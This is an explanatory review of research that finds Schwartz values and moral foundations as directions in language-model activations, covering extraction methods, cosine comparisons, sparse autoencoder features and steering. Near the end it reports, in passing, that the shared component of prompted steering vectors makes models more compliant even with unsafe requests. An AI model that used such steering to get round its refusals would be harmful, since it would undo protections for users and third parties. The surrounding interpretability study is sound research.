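# Schwartz Values and Moral Foundations as Directions in Language Model Activations

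## Schwartz values, moral foundations and activation directions

Schwartz's theory of basic human values describes what people consider important in life. It arranges values such as power, tradition and benevolence in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Moral Foundations Theory describes what people treat as moral matters and sorts these concerns into a small number of foundations, including care, loyalty and authority. Psychologists developed both theories to study people, and some researchers now apply them to large language models. They look for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to each value or foundation, then shift the activations along that direction while the model runs.

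This work raises two questions. The first is whether the directions, if a model has one for each value, are arranged as the psychological theories say the values are. The second is whether moving along one of them changes the model's decisions, such as what advice it gives, or only its questionnaire answers. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) examines how Schwartz's values are arranged inside models, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) does the same for moral foundations. Interpreting either result requires knowing what the two theories claim about people and how firmly the human data support them.

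### Schwartz's circle

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published his theory of values in 1992. He defines values as goals that hold across situations and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), he derives them from three requirements of human survival: people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with others, and the need of groups to survive and do well. Lists of values already existed, but Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) point out in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* that the theory was new in giving a rule for how values relate to one another.

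The original theory has ten values. The table lists them in their usual order around the circle, where the last value is next to the first. The left-hand column gives Schwartz's four higher-order values, which are broad groups of the ten.

| Higher-order value | Basic value | What it aims at | Subdivisions in the refined list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Power | control over people and resources | dominance, resources |
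| Self-enhancement | Achievement | personal success by social standards | none |
| On the border | Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | none |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | excitement, novelty and challenge | none |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | independent thought and action | thought, action |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | tolerance, concern, nature |
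| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | the welfare of people one deals with often | caring, dependability |
| Conservation | Tradition | respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | none |
| Conservation | Conformity | restraint of impulses that would upset others or break rules | rules, interpersonal |
| Conservation | Security | safety and stability for oneself and for society | personal, societal |

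The refined list has 19 values. It subdivides six of the original ten and adds humility, on the border between conservation and self-transcendence, and face (maintaining one's public image), on the border between self-enhancement and conservation.

Two values are neighbours if a person can pursue both in the same action, and opposites if pursuing one gets in the way of the other. Someone who leaves a steady job to travel serves stimulation and self-direction together but gives up security. Compatibility falls with distance around the circle, so researchers can check whether the values' links to things outside the questionnaire follow the same order. Religiosity, in Schwartz's example, is most strongly linked to tradition, and the link weakens step by step in both directions until it reaches hedonism.

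Schwartz treats the circle of values as a continuum, like the colour circle. Researchers can draw the boundaries wherever is convenient, dividing it into two values or nineteen. His theory specifies only the order of the values. Diagrams space them evenly, but Schwartz and Cieciuch state that the theory does not. This matters when comparing the circle with angles inside a model, because equal spacing is a stronger claim than the one psychologists have tested.

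### From ratings to priorities

In people, the circle is mainly a pattern of correlations across individuals. Researchers collect ratings from a few hundred respondents and check, for each pair of values, whether those who rate one highly also rate the other highly. People who put stimulation near the top, for example, tend to put security near the bottom. Researchers then use multidimensional scaling to plot the values on a plane, with highly correlated values close together, and check whether the points form a circle in the predicted order.

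The ratings usually come from the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Each item is a short portrait of a person. An item for self-direction, for example, might describe someone who likes to decide for herself how to do her work and does not want other people to plan it for her. Respondents rate how much the person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The items never use the word "value", since people may never have put their values into words. The 57-item version, the PVQ-RR, has three portraits for each of the 19 values, and the raw score for a value is the average of its three ratings.

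Raw scores are a poor guide to a person's priorities because some people rate everything highly. Suppose Ines gives the self-direction portraits an average rating of 5 and the whole questionnaire an average of 5.2, while Tom's averages are 4 and 3.1. Ines has the higher raw score for self-direction, but subtracting each person's overall average gives -0.2 for her and +0.9 for Tom. He puts self-direction well above his other values, while she puts it slightly below hers. Psychologists call this subtraction centring. Schwartz's reason for it is that values work through trade-offs, so their relative importance is what matters.

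In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) found that between 76% and 100% of the correlations among raw scores for the ten values were positive in five samples. People who rated one value highly tended to rate the others highly too, so few values appeared to conflict. After centring, the values formed a more nearly perfect circle and fitted better on a plane.

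Subtracting each person's mean score creates some of the apparent conflict between values. Each person's ten centred scores add up to zero, so if the ten values vary equally from person to person, the average correlation between two of them must be -1/9, or about -0.11, whatever the respondents care about. But centring fixes only the average, not which pairs correlate negatively and which positively. The theory predicts this pattern in advance, so data can still contradict it.

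Borg and Bardi worry instead that a person's average rating may carry information. Someone who rates every value low may not live by guiding principles very much, and centring discards that information.

### How well the circle holds across cultures

Schwartz's theory of basic values has held up pretty well across countries, with exceptions. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994) drew on 97 samples from 44 countries. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) first tested the refined list of values, with 6,059 people from ten countries, and the predicted order largely held.

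Schwartz and Cieciuch ran the most demanding test, gathering PVQ-RR data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups between 2017 and 2020. When they pooled the groups with equal weight, the 19 values fell in exactly the theorised order. They then compared each group's map with the pooled one, using an index on which 1 means identical and scores above 0.90 count as a match. All 49 groups matched on the first dimension and 40 on the second. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines scored below 0.85 on the second dimension, a clear mismatch.

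The group-by-group figures compare each group with the average of the same 49 groups, so they measure agreement with that average and only indirectly with the theory. Most of the samples were also convenience samples. Still, the pooled order agreed with the theory, which was not guaranteed.

Humility barely works as a scale because its three items correlate weakly with one another. In more than half of the groups, the questionnaire also had trouble separating achievement, dominance and wealth, the three self-enhancement values. This was worse in less developed countries, perhaps because fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less where life is precarious. The shorter 21-item PVQ separates only seven of the ten values in European survey data, so giving that version to a language model is unlikely to produce a clear ten-value profile.

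Schwartz (2022) concludes that people everywhere feel a tension between openness and conservation, and between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. "Everywhere" slightly overstates the finding, given the results from Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines, but few other models of human values are as good a reference structure as Schwartz's circle.

### Moral Foundations Theory

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the moral foundations in 2004, after reviewing earlier theories that included Schwartz's. They were arguing against psychologists who held that morality has a single basis, usually justice or the avoidance of harm. They compared morality to taste: cuisines differ enormously, but all of them have to please people with the same few kinds of taste receptor, and moral codes may likewise have to work with a few innate sensitivities.

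Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, describe five, each with an evolutionary problem behind it:

- **Care** grew out of the need to protect children, and shows itself as compassion for anyone who suffers.
- **Fairness** concerns cheating and cooperation between partners in an exchange.
- **Loyalty** holds coalitions together, and makes people angry at traitors.
- **Authority** governs relations within a hierarchy, where obedience and deference can be virtues.
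- **Sanctity**, which many papers call purity, began with the avoidance of disease. Its emotion is disgust.

On this account the foundations are a first draft of the moral mind, which every culture then edits. A society may base its morality mainly on one or two of them and let the rest weaken. Graham and colleagues insist that they are describing what people moralise about and take no position on what is right. They also expected their list to change. Haidt suggested liberty as a sixth foundation in 2012, and in 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a revision that splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (people getting what they deserve). The revised list has care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, but not liberty.

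A new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, measures the revised foundations and gives a score for each of the six. The moral foundations vignettes, a separate instrument, are short scenarios, each labelled with the foundation at stake. The set also includes scenarios in the same format that only break a convention, like wearing pyjamas to a formal dinner. Researchers studying models can use these to separate moral wrongness from oddness.

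Moral foundations theory predicts two groups of foundations. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, which protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together. Foundations should resemble others in their own group more than those in the other group. The theory doesn't arrange them in a circle, as Schwartz does with values, and Abootorabi and colleagues note that it names no opposing pairs. The 2023 revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Equality stays with care, but Abootorabi and colleagues count proportionality among the binding foundations. Two studies of the grouping can therefore test different versions of it.

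The two-group prediction of moral foundations theory is much easier to satisfy than Schwartz's circle. Five foundations make ten pairs, and the prediction is only that four of them (care with fairness, and the three pairs among the binding foundations) should be closer than the other six. Schwartz's nineteen values make 171 pairs, which are expected to rank by distance around the circle. A model could quite possibly reproduce the two groups by luck.

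The human evidence is also looser. Yu and colleagues read the research, including the 2023 revision, as support for a graded picture, because studies often find several moral dimensions but those dimensions are correlated. Brain imaging fits this picture, since different moral concerns produce overlapping activity with distinguishable patterns. The theory also allows cultures to neglect some foundations, so it is hard to say what data from a country would count against it. Researchers still dispute whether the foundations are separate or are all varieties of harm. It is reasonable to look for the two groups in a model, but they are a less strict standard than Schwartz's circle.

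### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, called the activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers share a running version of this list called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output back in.

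An activation made up of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A value direction or foundation direction is a vector in that space that researchers associate with one value or one foundation. The simplest way to compute one is to take the average activation on texts that express the value and subtract the average on texts that do not. This method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode many concepts approximately as directions. The hypothesis has a good deal of support, but nobody has shown that it holds for every concept.

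To compare two directions $u$ and $v$, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors, and -1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, with a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.2 can be far from chance.

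If all the value directions share a component, perhaps because they all came from texts about what matters in life, every cosine between them will be high and the values will all look alike. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore centre the directions by subtracting their average from each one before comparing them. As in the example of Ines and Tom, centring itself produces negative cosines. With twenty directions of equal length after the subtraction, the average cosine between two different ones must be -1/19. Negative cosines therefore support Schwartz's model only if they appear between the values he puts on opposite sides.

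The analogy is limited because Schwartz's circle describes how priorities vary from one person to the next, while the cosines describe how one network stores different kinds of text. A passage praising obedience and a passage praising independence recommend opposite things, but both are about rules and who gets to make them, so a model might well store them close together. That would not refute Schwartz, nor would it necessarily mean that the model represents values poorly. If the directions do fall into a circle, the result would be interesting because shared topic probably doesn't fully explain it.

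A direction can also be used to read activations. Projecting an activation onto a direction gives a single number that measures how far the activation lies along that direction. A linear probe works similarly. It is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and uses the total to choose a label such as "loyalty" or "not loyalty". If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may or may not use it.

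Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, start from the other end, without a list of values in hand. Single numbers in an activation tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret one by one. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of features from a large learned set, with only a few switched on at a time:

$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + b$$

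Each $d$ is the direction of one feature, each $f$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Because so few of the $f$ are nonzero, a feature often responds to something a person can name. Researchers then look for features that correspond to concepts such as care or tradition.

Steering is the tool that tests for cause and effect. While the model runs, the researcher changes the activation at a chosen layer, most simply by adding a multiple of the direction $v$:

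$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The steering strength is $\alpha$. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the value and a negative one pushes it away, without changing the model's weights. If the output shifts as expected, the direction has some effect on behaviour, which a probe alone cannot show. A strong enough push might also just damage the model, so Yu and colleagues check that it keeps its general abilities.

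Researchers also have to choose which output to examine. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards self-direction and gives it the portrait of the woman who wants to plan her own work. The model answers "very much like me". But if a user writes that her parents want her to take over the family shop and she would rather not, the same steered model may still tell her to respect their wishes.

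## How the directions are extracted

To get a direction for care, a researcher has to compare texts about care with other texts, such as neutral sentences, texts about loyalty, or descriptions of bad manners or cruelty. Each comparison produces a different vector, but researchers could call any of them a care direction. Studies of value directions use quite different comparison texts, which probably explains some of the differences between their results.

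### Difference in means

With $A$ for the texts that express the value, $B$ for the comparison texts and $h$ for the activation at a chosen layer, the difference in means is

$$v=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}h_i-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}h_j$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (2.0, 0.5) for $A$ and (1.2, 0.9) for $B$. The direction is the first average minus the second, (0.8, -0.4). Steering with a strength of 2 adds twice this direction to the model's activation, so (1, 1) becomes (2.6, 0.2).

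If we keep the texts in $A$ but replace $B$ with texts whose average is (1.6, -0.3), the direction becomes (0.4, 0.8). This is at a right angle to the old direction, although the model and the texts about the value are the same. Real comparison sets will usually be more alike than these two, but the direction always depends on $B$ as much as on $A$.

### What the studies compare

Abootorabi and colleagues compare a value-aligned answer with a "value-neutral" answer to the same question. Most of their material comes from Touché23-ValueEval, a collection of 9,324 arguments that crowdworkers labelled with the values behind them. The researchers turn an argument's conclusion into a question and use the supporting premise as the value-aligned answer. A language model, Gemma 4, then writes the neutral answer. With 911 items adapted from psychological questionnaires, this gives 26,428 examples for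 20 values, which are Schwartz's refined 19 and an added one for objectivity. The researchers sample only 200 pairs per value to extract the directions.

Gemma writes each neutral answer to one of six instructions, such as challenging the cost of a proposal, disputing its factual basis or pointing out side effects, so these answers are not very neutral. If the question is whether to ban whaling, the aligned answer might support a ban for the sake of nature, while the neutral one objects that nobody could enforce it. Subtracting one from the other leaves both concern for nature and the difference between supporting a proposal and objecting to it.

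Human authors wrote most of the aligned answers and a machine wrote the neutral ones, so the directions could also reflect writing style. Abootorabi and colleagues checked this by having Gemma paraphrase the questions and both answers, and their main results held. Paraphrasing does not remove an objection from an answer, however. Centring removes the objecting component from comparisons between directions if it is about the same for all 20 values, but the component stays in the vector that a researcher adds to the model.

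One argument can be labeled with several values, so the examples for tradition may include some that also express conformity, and the two directions may resemble each other because they share texts. For this reason, Abootorabi and colleagues describe their directions as aggregates and repeat the analysis on a subset in which about half the examples have a single label. They also checked 100 generated answers by hand and accepted 89. Most of the others were rejected because the neutral answer also expressed the value or the two answers were too similar. For moral foundations, they built a smaller set of 1,200 examples in the same way, starting from Reddit posts on which at least three annotators fully agreed.

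*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) starts from 26,334 opening messages that real users sent to chatbots. The model under study answers each message, and GPT-4o-mini sorts the answers by whether they express a given value. The researchers average the activations over all the tokens of each answer, and the direction is the difference between the two groups' means.

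The same model writes both groups of texts, so they don't differ in whether a human or a machine wrote them. The activations also come from a model expressing the value in its own answers, whereas in the other studies the model reads texts written by others. A model can represent that a passage is about tradition without being more likely to express that value, so directions taken from its own answers may be better suited to steering.

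The weakness of this method is that the two groups of answers differ in topic as well as in value. For example, answers to questions about weddings will express tradition more often than answers to questions about spreadsheets. Averaging over many varied prompts reduces noise from individual prompts, as Han and colleagues argue, but a larger sample will not remove the effect of a topic that regularly accompanies a value.

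Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, ran into the topic problem when they asked GPT-4o for sentences for and against security. The sentences in favour often mentioned digital and financial matters, while those against used words like "individual" and "policies". The two sets shared only three of their 25 most frequent words. A direction extracted from these texts would partly represent the topic of online safety.

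The ConVA method compares texts with matched contexts. GPT-4o writes 100 short texts that embody a value, in the first or third person and as statements or questions. It then rewrites each one so that the character acts in the opposite way, keeping the situation and grammar as close to the original as possible. For example, if Mara takes a permanent job because she wants a steady income, in the rewritten text she turns it down because she wants to see what else comes along. With contexts matched this way, the two sets shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, and most of the others related to the value, such as "safe" in one set and "unpredictability" in the other. Three people checked 200 of the texts for all ten values and judged 95% to 99% of them suitable.

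A hundred pairs are enough for the models Jin and colleagues tested, though only narrowly for some values. With 80 pairs, they controlled Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as well as before for hedonism and stimulation, but their control fell by roughly 13% to 40% for achievement and power.

ConVA compares a value with its opposite, whereas Abootorabi and colleagues at least try to compare it with its absence. In Schwartz's circle, the opposite of security is openness to change, and two of the words that remained on the negative side, "freely" and "unpredictability", express openness. Jin and colleagues' security direction is therefore something like security minus openness. This may well make it a strong vector for steering, but it is less suitable for testing Schwartz's theory, because the texts already contain some of the opposition that the test is supposed to find.

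Yu and colleagues expand the moral foundations vignettes to about 200 scenarios per foundation, using GPT-5 mini and human checkers. They record the activation at the last token of each scenario, take the difference in means between a foundation and a comparison set, and scale it to length 1. The comparison set is either the other foundations or the vignettes about breaches of social norms, such as a guest wearing pyjamas to dinner. Comparing care with the other foundations largely cancels whatever moral violations have in common, including their wrongness. Comparing it with the social norm vignettes keeps wrongness in the direction and cancels the format of the vignettes and the oddness of the behaviour.

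Comparing each foundation with the others restricts the angles between the directions, just as centring does. With five foundations and the same number of texts for each, the five differences add up to zero. If they also have equal lengths, the average cosine between two of them must be -1/4, whatever the texts are about.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, pairs each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Each of the six foundations has 40 pairs, 32 of which are used to compute its direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote candidate pairs from handwritten examples, and automatic checks filtered the candidates. The foundations come from the older list that includes liberty, so they do not match the six in the MFQ-2.

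The same work shows most clearly how much the comparison set matters. Reblitz-Richardson extracted directions for six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammatical number and formality. When each concept had its own matched twins, the average cosine between the directions was 0.013. In another version, six non-moral concepts shared a single pool of 40 neutral statements, and the average cosine rose to 0.53. Each direction in that version comes from a linear probe trained to distinguish one concept from the same neutral statements, so all six tend to point away from whatever is peculiar about those statements. A researcher who saw only the second result might have concluded that the model represents tense and formality in similar ways.

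### Probe weights

The weights of a linear probe can serve as a direction too. Jin and colleagues' probe estimates the probability that an activation $h$ comes from a text expressing the value:

$$P(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+c)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $c$. The direction is $w$ scaled to length 1. Reblitz-Richardson extracts the moral foundation directions the same way.

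Probe weights and difference in means can give different directions for the same texts, because probe weights also depend on how much each number varies. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the difference in means is (0.8, -0.4), the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. If the numbers vary independently and both sets have the same bell-shaped spread, the best weights are the differences divided by the variances, or (0.2, -1.6). The probe gives the second number more weight because it varies less from text to text, even though the averages differ more in the first. The cosine between the two directions is about 0.55.

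The two methods give different results in practice. Reblitz-Richardson reports an average cosine between the moral foundations of 0.41 with difference in means and 0.22 with probe weights. Cosines from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the studies use the same comparison sets and methods.

Each of Reblitz-Richardson's probes for OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, learns 2,049 numbers from only 64 sentences, so many different sets of weights could separate the examples perfectly. To test how much the directions depended on the particular sentences, Reblitz-Richardson redrew the training pairs 200 times and retrained the probes. From the seventh of the 16 layers onwards, the new directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original ones, with one marginal exception. In earlier layers, the average was mostly slightly below 0.8. The directions in the later layers are therefore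 reasonably stable, though a cosine of 0.8 still means an angle of about 37 degrees.

Jin and colleagues inspected the directions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by computing which words each one makes more likely when the model turns its activations into text. For achievement, these included "perseverance" and "persistence", and for hedonism, "indulge" and "treats". For power, they included "politician", a programming term and several word fragments. For benevolence, most of the recognisable words were forms of "volunteer", which suggests that the direction may reflect a typical way of being kind in GPT-4o's examples rather than kindness in general.

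### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break a broad direction into smaller parts. Yu and colleagues take the direction that contrasts a moral foundation with social norms, compute its cosine similarity with the direction of every SAE feature, and keep the ten features with the highest similarity. For steering, they add the ten feature directions and scale the sum to length 1.

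Researchers find out what a feature responds to by running the model on 50,000 web documents and collecting the passages where the feature is most active. GPT-5.1 describes what the passages have in common, and people check the descriptions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some features for care respond to physical suffering and others to emotional distress, while a single care direction combines both.

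An SAE learns its features without a list of foundations, but Yu and colleagues choose among those features by their similarity to a difference in means. The chosen features are therefore not fully independent evidence that a model contains the foundations, and a poor comparison set would lead to the wrong ones. A person can catch some of these mistakes by reading the feature descriptions, for example by noticing that a supposed care feature responds to hospitals in general. The method is also limited because researchers have published SAEs for only some of the models they study.

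Sparse Activation Steering (SAS), one of the methods Abootorabi and colleagues test, converts the activations for the aligned and neutral answers into SAE features before taking the difference. It then drops features that both answers share and features that are too rarely active to be reliable. To steer the model, SAS adds the remaining difference to the features of the current activation and converts the result back into an activation. An SAE never reproduces an activation exactly, so SAS also adds back what the conversion lost.

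### Vectors optimised for an answer

The methods described so far start from the activations that texts produce. Another group searches for a vector that makes the model produce a desired output. Abootorabi and colleagues test three methods of this kind.

OPT, short for optimisation steering, starts with an adjustable vector $v$ and leaves the model's weights alone. For each question it computes a loss, which is in essence

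$$L(v)=-\log P_v(\text{aligned answer})-\log\bigl(1-P_v(\text{neutral answer})\bigr)$$

where $P_v$ is the probability the model gives an answer while $v$ is added to its activations. If both answers start at 0.5, the loss is about 1.39. A vector that moves them to 0.8 and 0.2 brings it down to about 0.45. Gradient descent changes $v$ in small steps, each of which lowers the loss a little.

Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) also learns a vector from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. During training it randomly multiplies the vector by 1 or -1 and reverses the preference when the sign is negative. The same vector should then push the model towards the value when added and away from it when subtracted.

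COLD-Steer imitates a single step of ordinary training. It computes the gradient of the loss on value-aligned answers, changes the weights slightly along that gradient, and measures how the activations shift. It then restores the original weights and steers by adding a scaled version of the shift, signed to lower the loss. Abootorabi and colleagues average the shift over the training prompts to get one vector per value.

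Optimisation can produce any vector that changes the answer, even one that doesn't represent the value. In the study's dataset, the aligned answers support a proposal and the neutral ones object to it, so a vector that merely makes the model more agreeable could score well on all 20 values. A difference in means would also contain this agreeableness, but it would include everything else that separates the two sets of answers on average, including the value. This is probably part of the reason the study's optimised vectors show almost no trace of Schwartz's circle, while difference in means and SAS partly reproduce it.

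To compare these different methods, Abootorabi and colleagues define each method's direction as the average steered activation minus the average original activation. For OPT and BiPO, this difference is the learned vector. It loses some information for SphericalSteer, which rotates an activation towards the value without changing its length, and for ODESteer, which moves an activation along a curved path in small steps.

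### Intrinsic and prompted values

A chatbot may express the value of tradition because of its training or because someone has told it to value tradition. Han and colleagues call these intrinsic and prompted expression, and ask whether both use the same direction. They note that earlier researchers had each picked one approach. Su and colleagues (2025) instructed the model to express a value, while Jin and colleagues did not.

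To obtain both vectors, Han and colleagues have the model answer every user message twice. For the intrinsic answer, the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts) is empty. For the prompted answer, it defines the value and tells the model to prioritise it, using one of 500 wordings picked at random for each message. GPT-4o-mini sorts each batch into answers that express the value and answers that don't, and the difference in means between these two groups is the vector for that batch. Both groups behind the prompted vector therefore consist of answers given with the instruction.

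The intrinsic and prompted vectors for a value point in partly the same direction. To see what each has to itself, Han and colleagues remove from one vector the part that lies along the other, which mathematicians call orthogonalising:

$$v_{\text{int}\perp}=v_{\text{int}}-\frac{v_{\text{int}}\cdot v_{\text{pr}}}{v_{\text{pr}}\cdot v_{\text{pr}}}\,v_{\text{pr}}$$

For example, if the intrinsic vector is (3, 1) and the prompted vector is (2, 0), their dot product is 6, and the prompted vector's dot product with itself is 4. The formula therefore subtracts 6/4 = 1.5 times the prompted vector, which leaves (0, 1). The squared length falls from 10 to 1, so a tenth of it remains.

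Reversing the roles of the two vectors leaves (0.2, -0.6) of the prompted vector and reduces its squared length from 4 to 0.4. A tenth remains again, because the share of squared length that remains depends only on the angle between the vectors and is therefore always the same for both. If one remainder steers a model much better than the other, the reason can't be that it kept a larger share of its vector. It could still be longer, because the original vectors may differ in length.

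Han and colleagues find that the prompted remainder still shifts questionnaire answers considerably, while the intrinsic remainder often has little effect on them. Instructions therefore seem to add something that the model's unprompted answers lack.

Han and colleagues use a second decomposition that treats the two vectors symmetrically. Two vectors that aren't parallel span a plane. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the axis in this plane that accounts for the most of their total squared length. Han and colleagues call this the shared axis. The axis at a right angle to it captures the contrast between the two vectors. They call its direction on the intrinsic vector's side the intrinsic-unique axis and the opposite direction the prompted-unique axis.

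For example, an intrinsic vector of (3, 1) and a prompted vector of (2, 0) lie mostly along their shared axis, which is about (0.97, 0.23). The intrinsic-unique axis is about (-0.23, 0.97). The intrinsic vector has components of 3.15 along the shared axis and 0.28 along the intrinsic-unique axis, while the prompted vector has components of 1.95 and -0.46.

The name "unique" is slightly misleading. The two vectors span a plane, so removing the shared axis leaves only one dimension for both. The intrinsic-unique and prompted-unique axes therefore point in opposite directions in any model. The decomposition shows how the two vectors differ, but it can't show that the model has two separate mechanisms. For evidence of separate mechanisms, Han and colleagues rely on examining individual neurons and steering along the parts.

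Some evidence suggests that the shared axis, rather than the contrast axis, carries the value. The ten shared axes form groups that resemble Schwartz's higher-order values, and the contrast axes do not.

### Value neurons

A direction describes a pattern in the residual stream but not which parts of the network produce it. Each layer of a transformer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made up of thousands of neurons. A neuron reads the stream, computes one number and adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, multiplied by that number. With $a_i$ for the number and $w_i$ for the output vector of neuron $i$, the whole block adds

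$$\Delta x=\sum_i a_i w_i$$

Han and colleagues look for neurons whose output vectors $w_i$ lie largely in the plane of the intrinsic and prompted vectors. They project each $w_i$ onto the plane, rank the neurons by projection length and keep the top few per cent. A neuron then counts as shared, intrinsic-unique or prompted-unique if its projection is within 30 degrees of the axis for that category. In the example above, a neuron whose projection is (1, 0.3) is about 3 degrees from the shared axis, so it counts as shared.

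This method measures what a neuron would add to the model's activations, but not when the neuron is active. Ranking by length also favours neurons with large output vectors, even if most of the vector lies outside the plane. Han and colleagues therefore tested the neurons directly. When they increased the activity of only the selected neurons, the model expressed the value more, and the shared neurons often had the largest effect.

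They also used a language model to describe what the neurons respond to. Shared neurons for security in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to institutional risk and safety. Intrinsic-unique neurons tend to respond to situations associated with a value, even when the text doesn't name it. For example, those for achievement become active when a text mentions personal projects, effort or recovery from a setback. Prompted-unique neurons respond more to fixed vocabulary, such as "warning" and "threat" for security. Because these descriptions were generated automatically and cover only selected neurons, they are better treated as illustrations than as proof.

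### What the unique parts do

The same contrast between situations and set vocabulary appears in a steered model's text. Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each vector, and with each remainder after orthogonalising, while it answered questions about dilemmas. The table gives two of their measures of how varied the answers were. The share of distinct word pairs is lower when a model repeats itself. They calculated the variation in meaning from numerical representations of whole answers.

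| Vector added | Distinct word pairs | Variation in meaning | Frequent words for achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 0.362 | 0.563 | work, project, high |
| Prompted | 0.342 | 0.549 | achievement, growth, goals |
| Intrinsic remainder | 0.402 | 0.568 | provide, consider, term |
| Prompted remainder | 0.203 | 0.555 | achieve, excellence, goal |

The full vectors differ only slightly, and they tie on one measure that corrects for length. The large gap in word pairs is between the remainders. Steering with the prompted remainder makes the model repeat the value's name and synonyms for it, which fits the common complaint that chatbots overdo the roles they play.

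Han and colleagues conclude that the intrinsic-unique part promotes diversity, but the evidence for that half of their conclusion is weaker. The intrinsic-unique part often has little effect on the value, and its frequent words ("provide", "consider", "term") have no obvious connection to achievement. A vector that barely changes the answers would leave the model's ordinary variety intact. Without steering, answers are more varied when the system prompt is empty than when it names a value. Han and colleagues attribute the intrinsic vector's diversity to this difference, but the same difference would be expected if the prompted part reduced variety and the intrinsic part added none.

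They also found that intrinsic vectors, especially their remainders, raise the probability of a broader range of words. This evidence is a little more direct, though a vector with no particular meaning might also affect a broad range of words.

The prompted vectors share a component that is not specific to any one value. For each of the ten values, Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one. The ten differences have an average cosine of 0.476, and their mean accounts for between 48% and 68% of the variation among them. They would be expected to be largely unrelated if the instruction only strengthened the value in question. Han and colleagues found that this shared component makes models more compliant in general, even with unsafe requests. On harmless tasks, it helped models follow instructions they could already follow, such as using the right grammatical gender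 in a translation, but barely helped with instructions beyond their ability.

The way the prompted vector is built probably explains why it includes compliance. Every prompted answer comes from a model instructed to express the value, so the answers that express it are also the ones that follow the instruction. Subtracting one group from the other, those that express the value and those that don't, therefore captures the value and compliance together. Intrinsic answers are generated without such an instruction.

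A prompted direction for self-direction, the value of thinking and acting independently, probably also contains a tendency to follow orders, which conflicts with that value. If steering along this direction raises the model's ratings of portraits of independent people, part of the increase may come from the model's tendency to give the answer that someone seems to want.

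## Recognising values and foundations in new text

A direction may partly reflect the topics or writing style of the texts it came from. Applying it to another kind of text can test this. If a loyalty direction comes from one-sentence scenarios but also picks out Reddit posts about loyalty, it probably captures something that both kinds of text share. Such tests read the model's activations without changing them.

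### From explanations to events

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on abstract explanations of values, then applied them to accounts of events and to reasoning about decisions. It used six open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The ten values were patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest, so the results are only indirect evidence about Schwartz's values.

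For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. A language model explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for how strongly it evokes the value in context. In one explanation of patriotism, "patriotism" scored 6, "nation" 4 and "loyalty" 3. The probe learns to predict these scores from the activation $x$ at each token:

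$$P(x)=\max(0,\;w\cdot x+c)$$

Zhang and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and picked a layer where the predictions closely matched GPT-4o's scores on held-out explanations. In most of the models, this layer was near the middle. To score a whole text, they averaged the probe's output over its tokens.

They then ran all ten probes on texts about each value. In Qwen3-8B, the patriotism probe averaged 0.25 on event texts about patriotism, and the highest of the other nine probes averaged 0.16. The patriotism probe's lead is 0.09, or 36% of its own score. The table gives the averages over all ten values.

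| Texts | Score of the matching probe in Qwen3-8B | Lead over the best other probe, range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out explanations of the value | 0.31 | 21% to 30% |
| Accounts of events | 0.20 | 20% to 32% |
| Reasoning about decisions | 0.29 | 22% to 30% |

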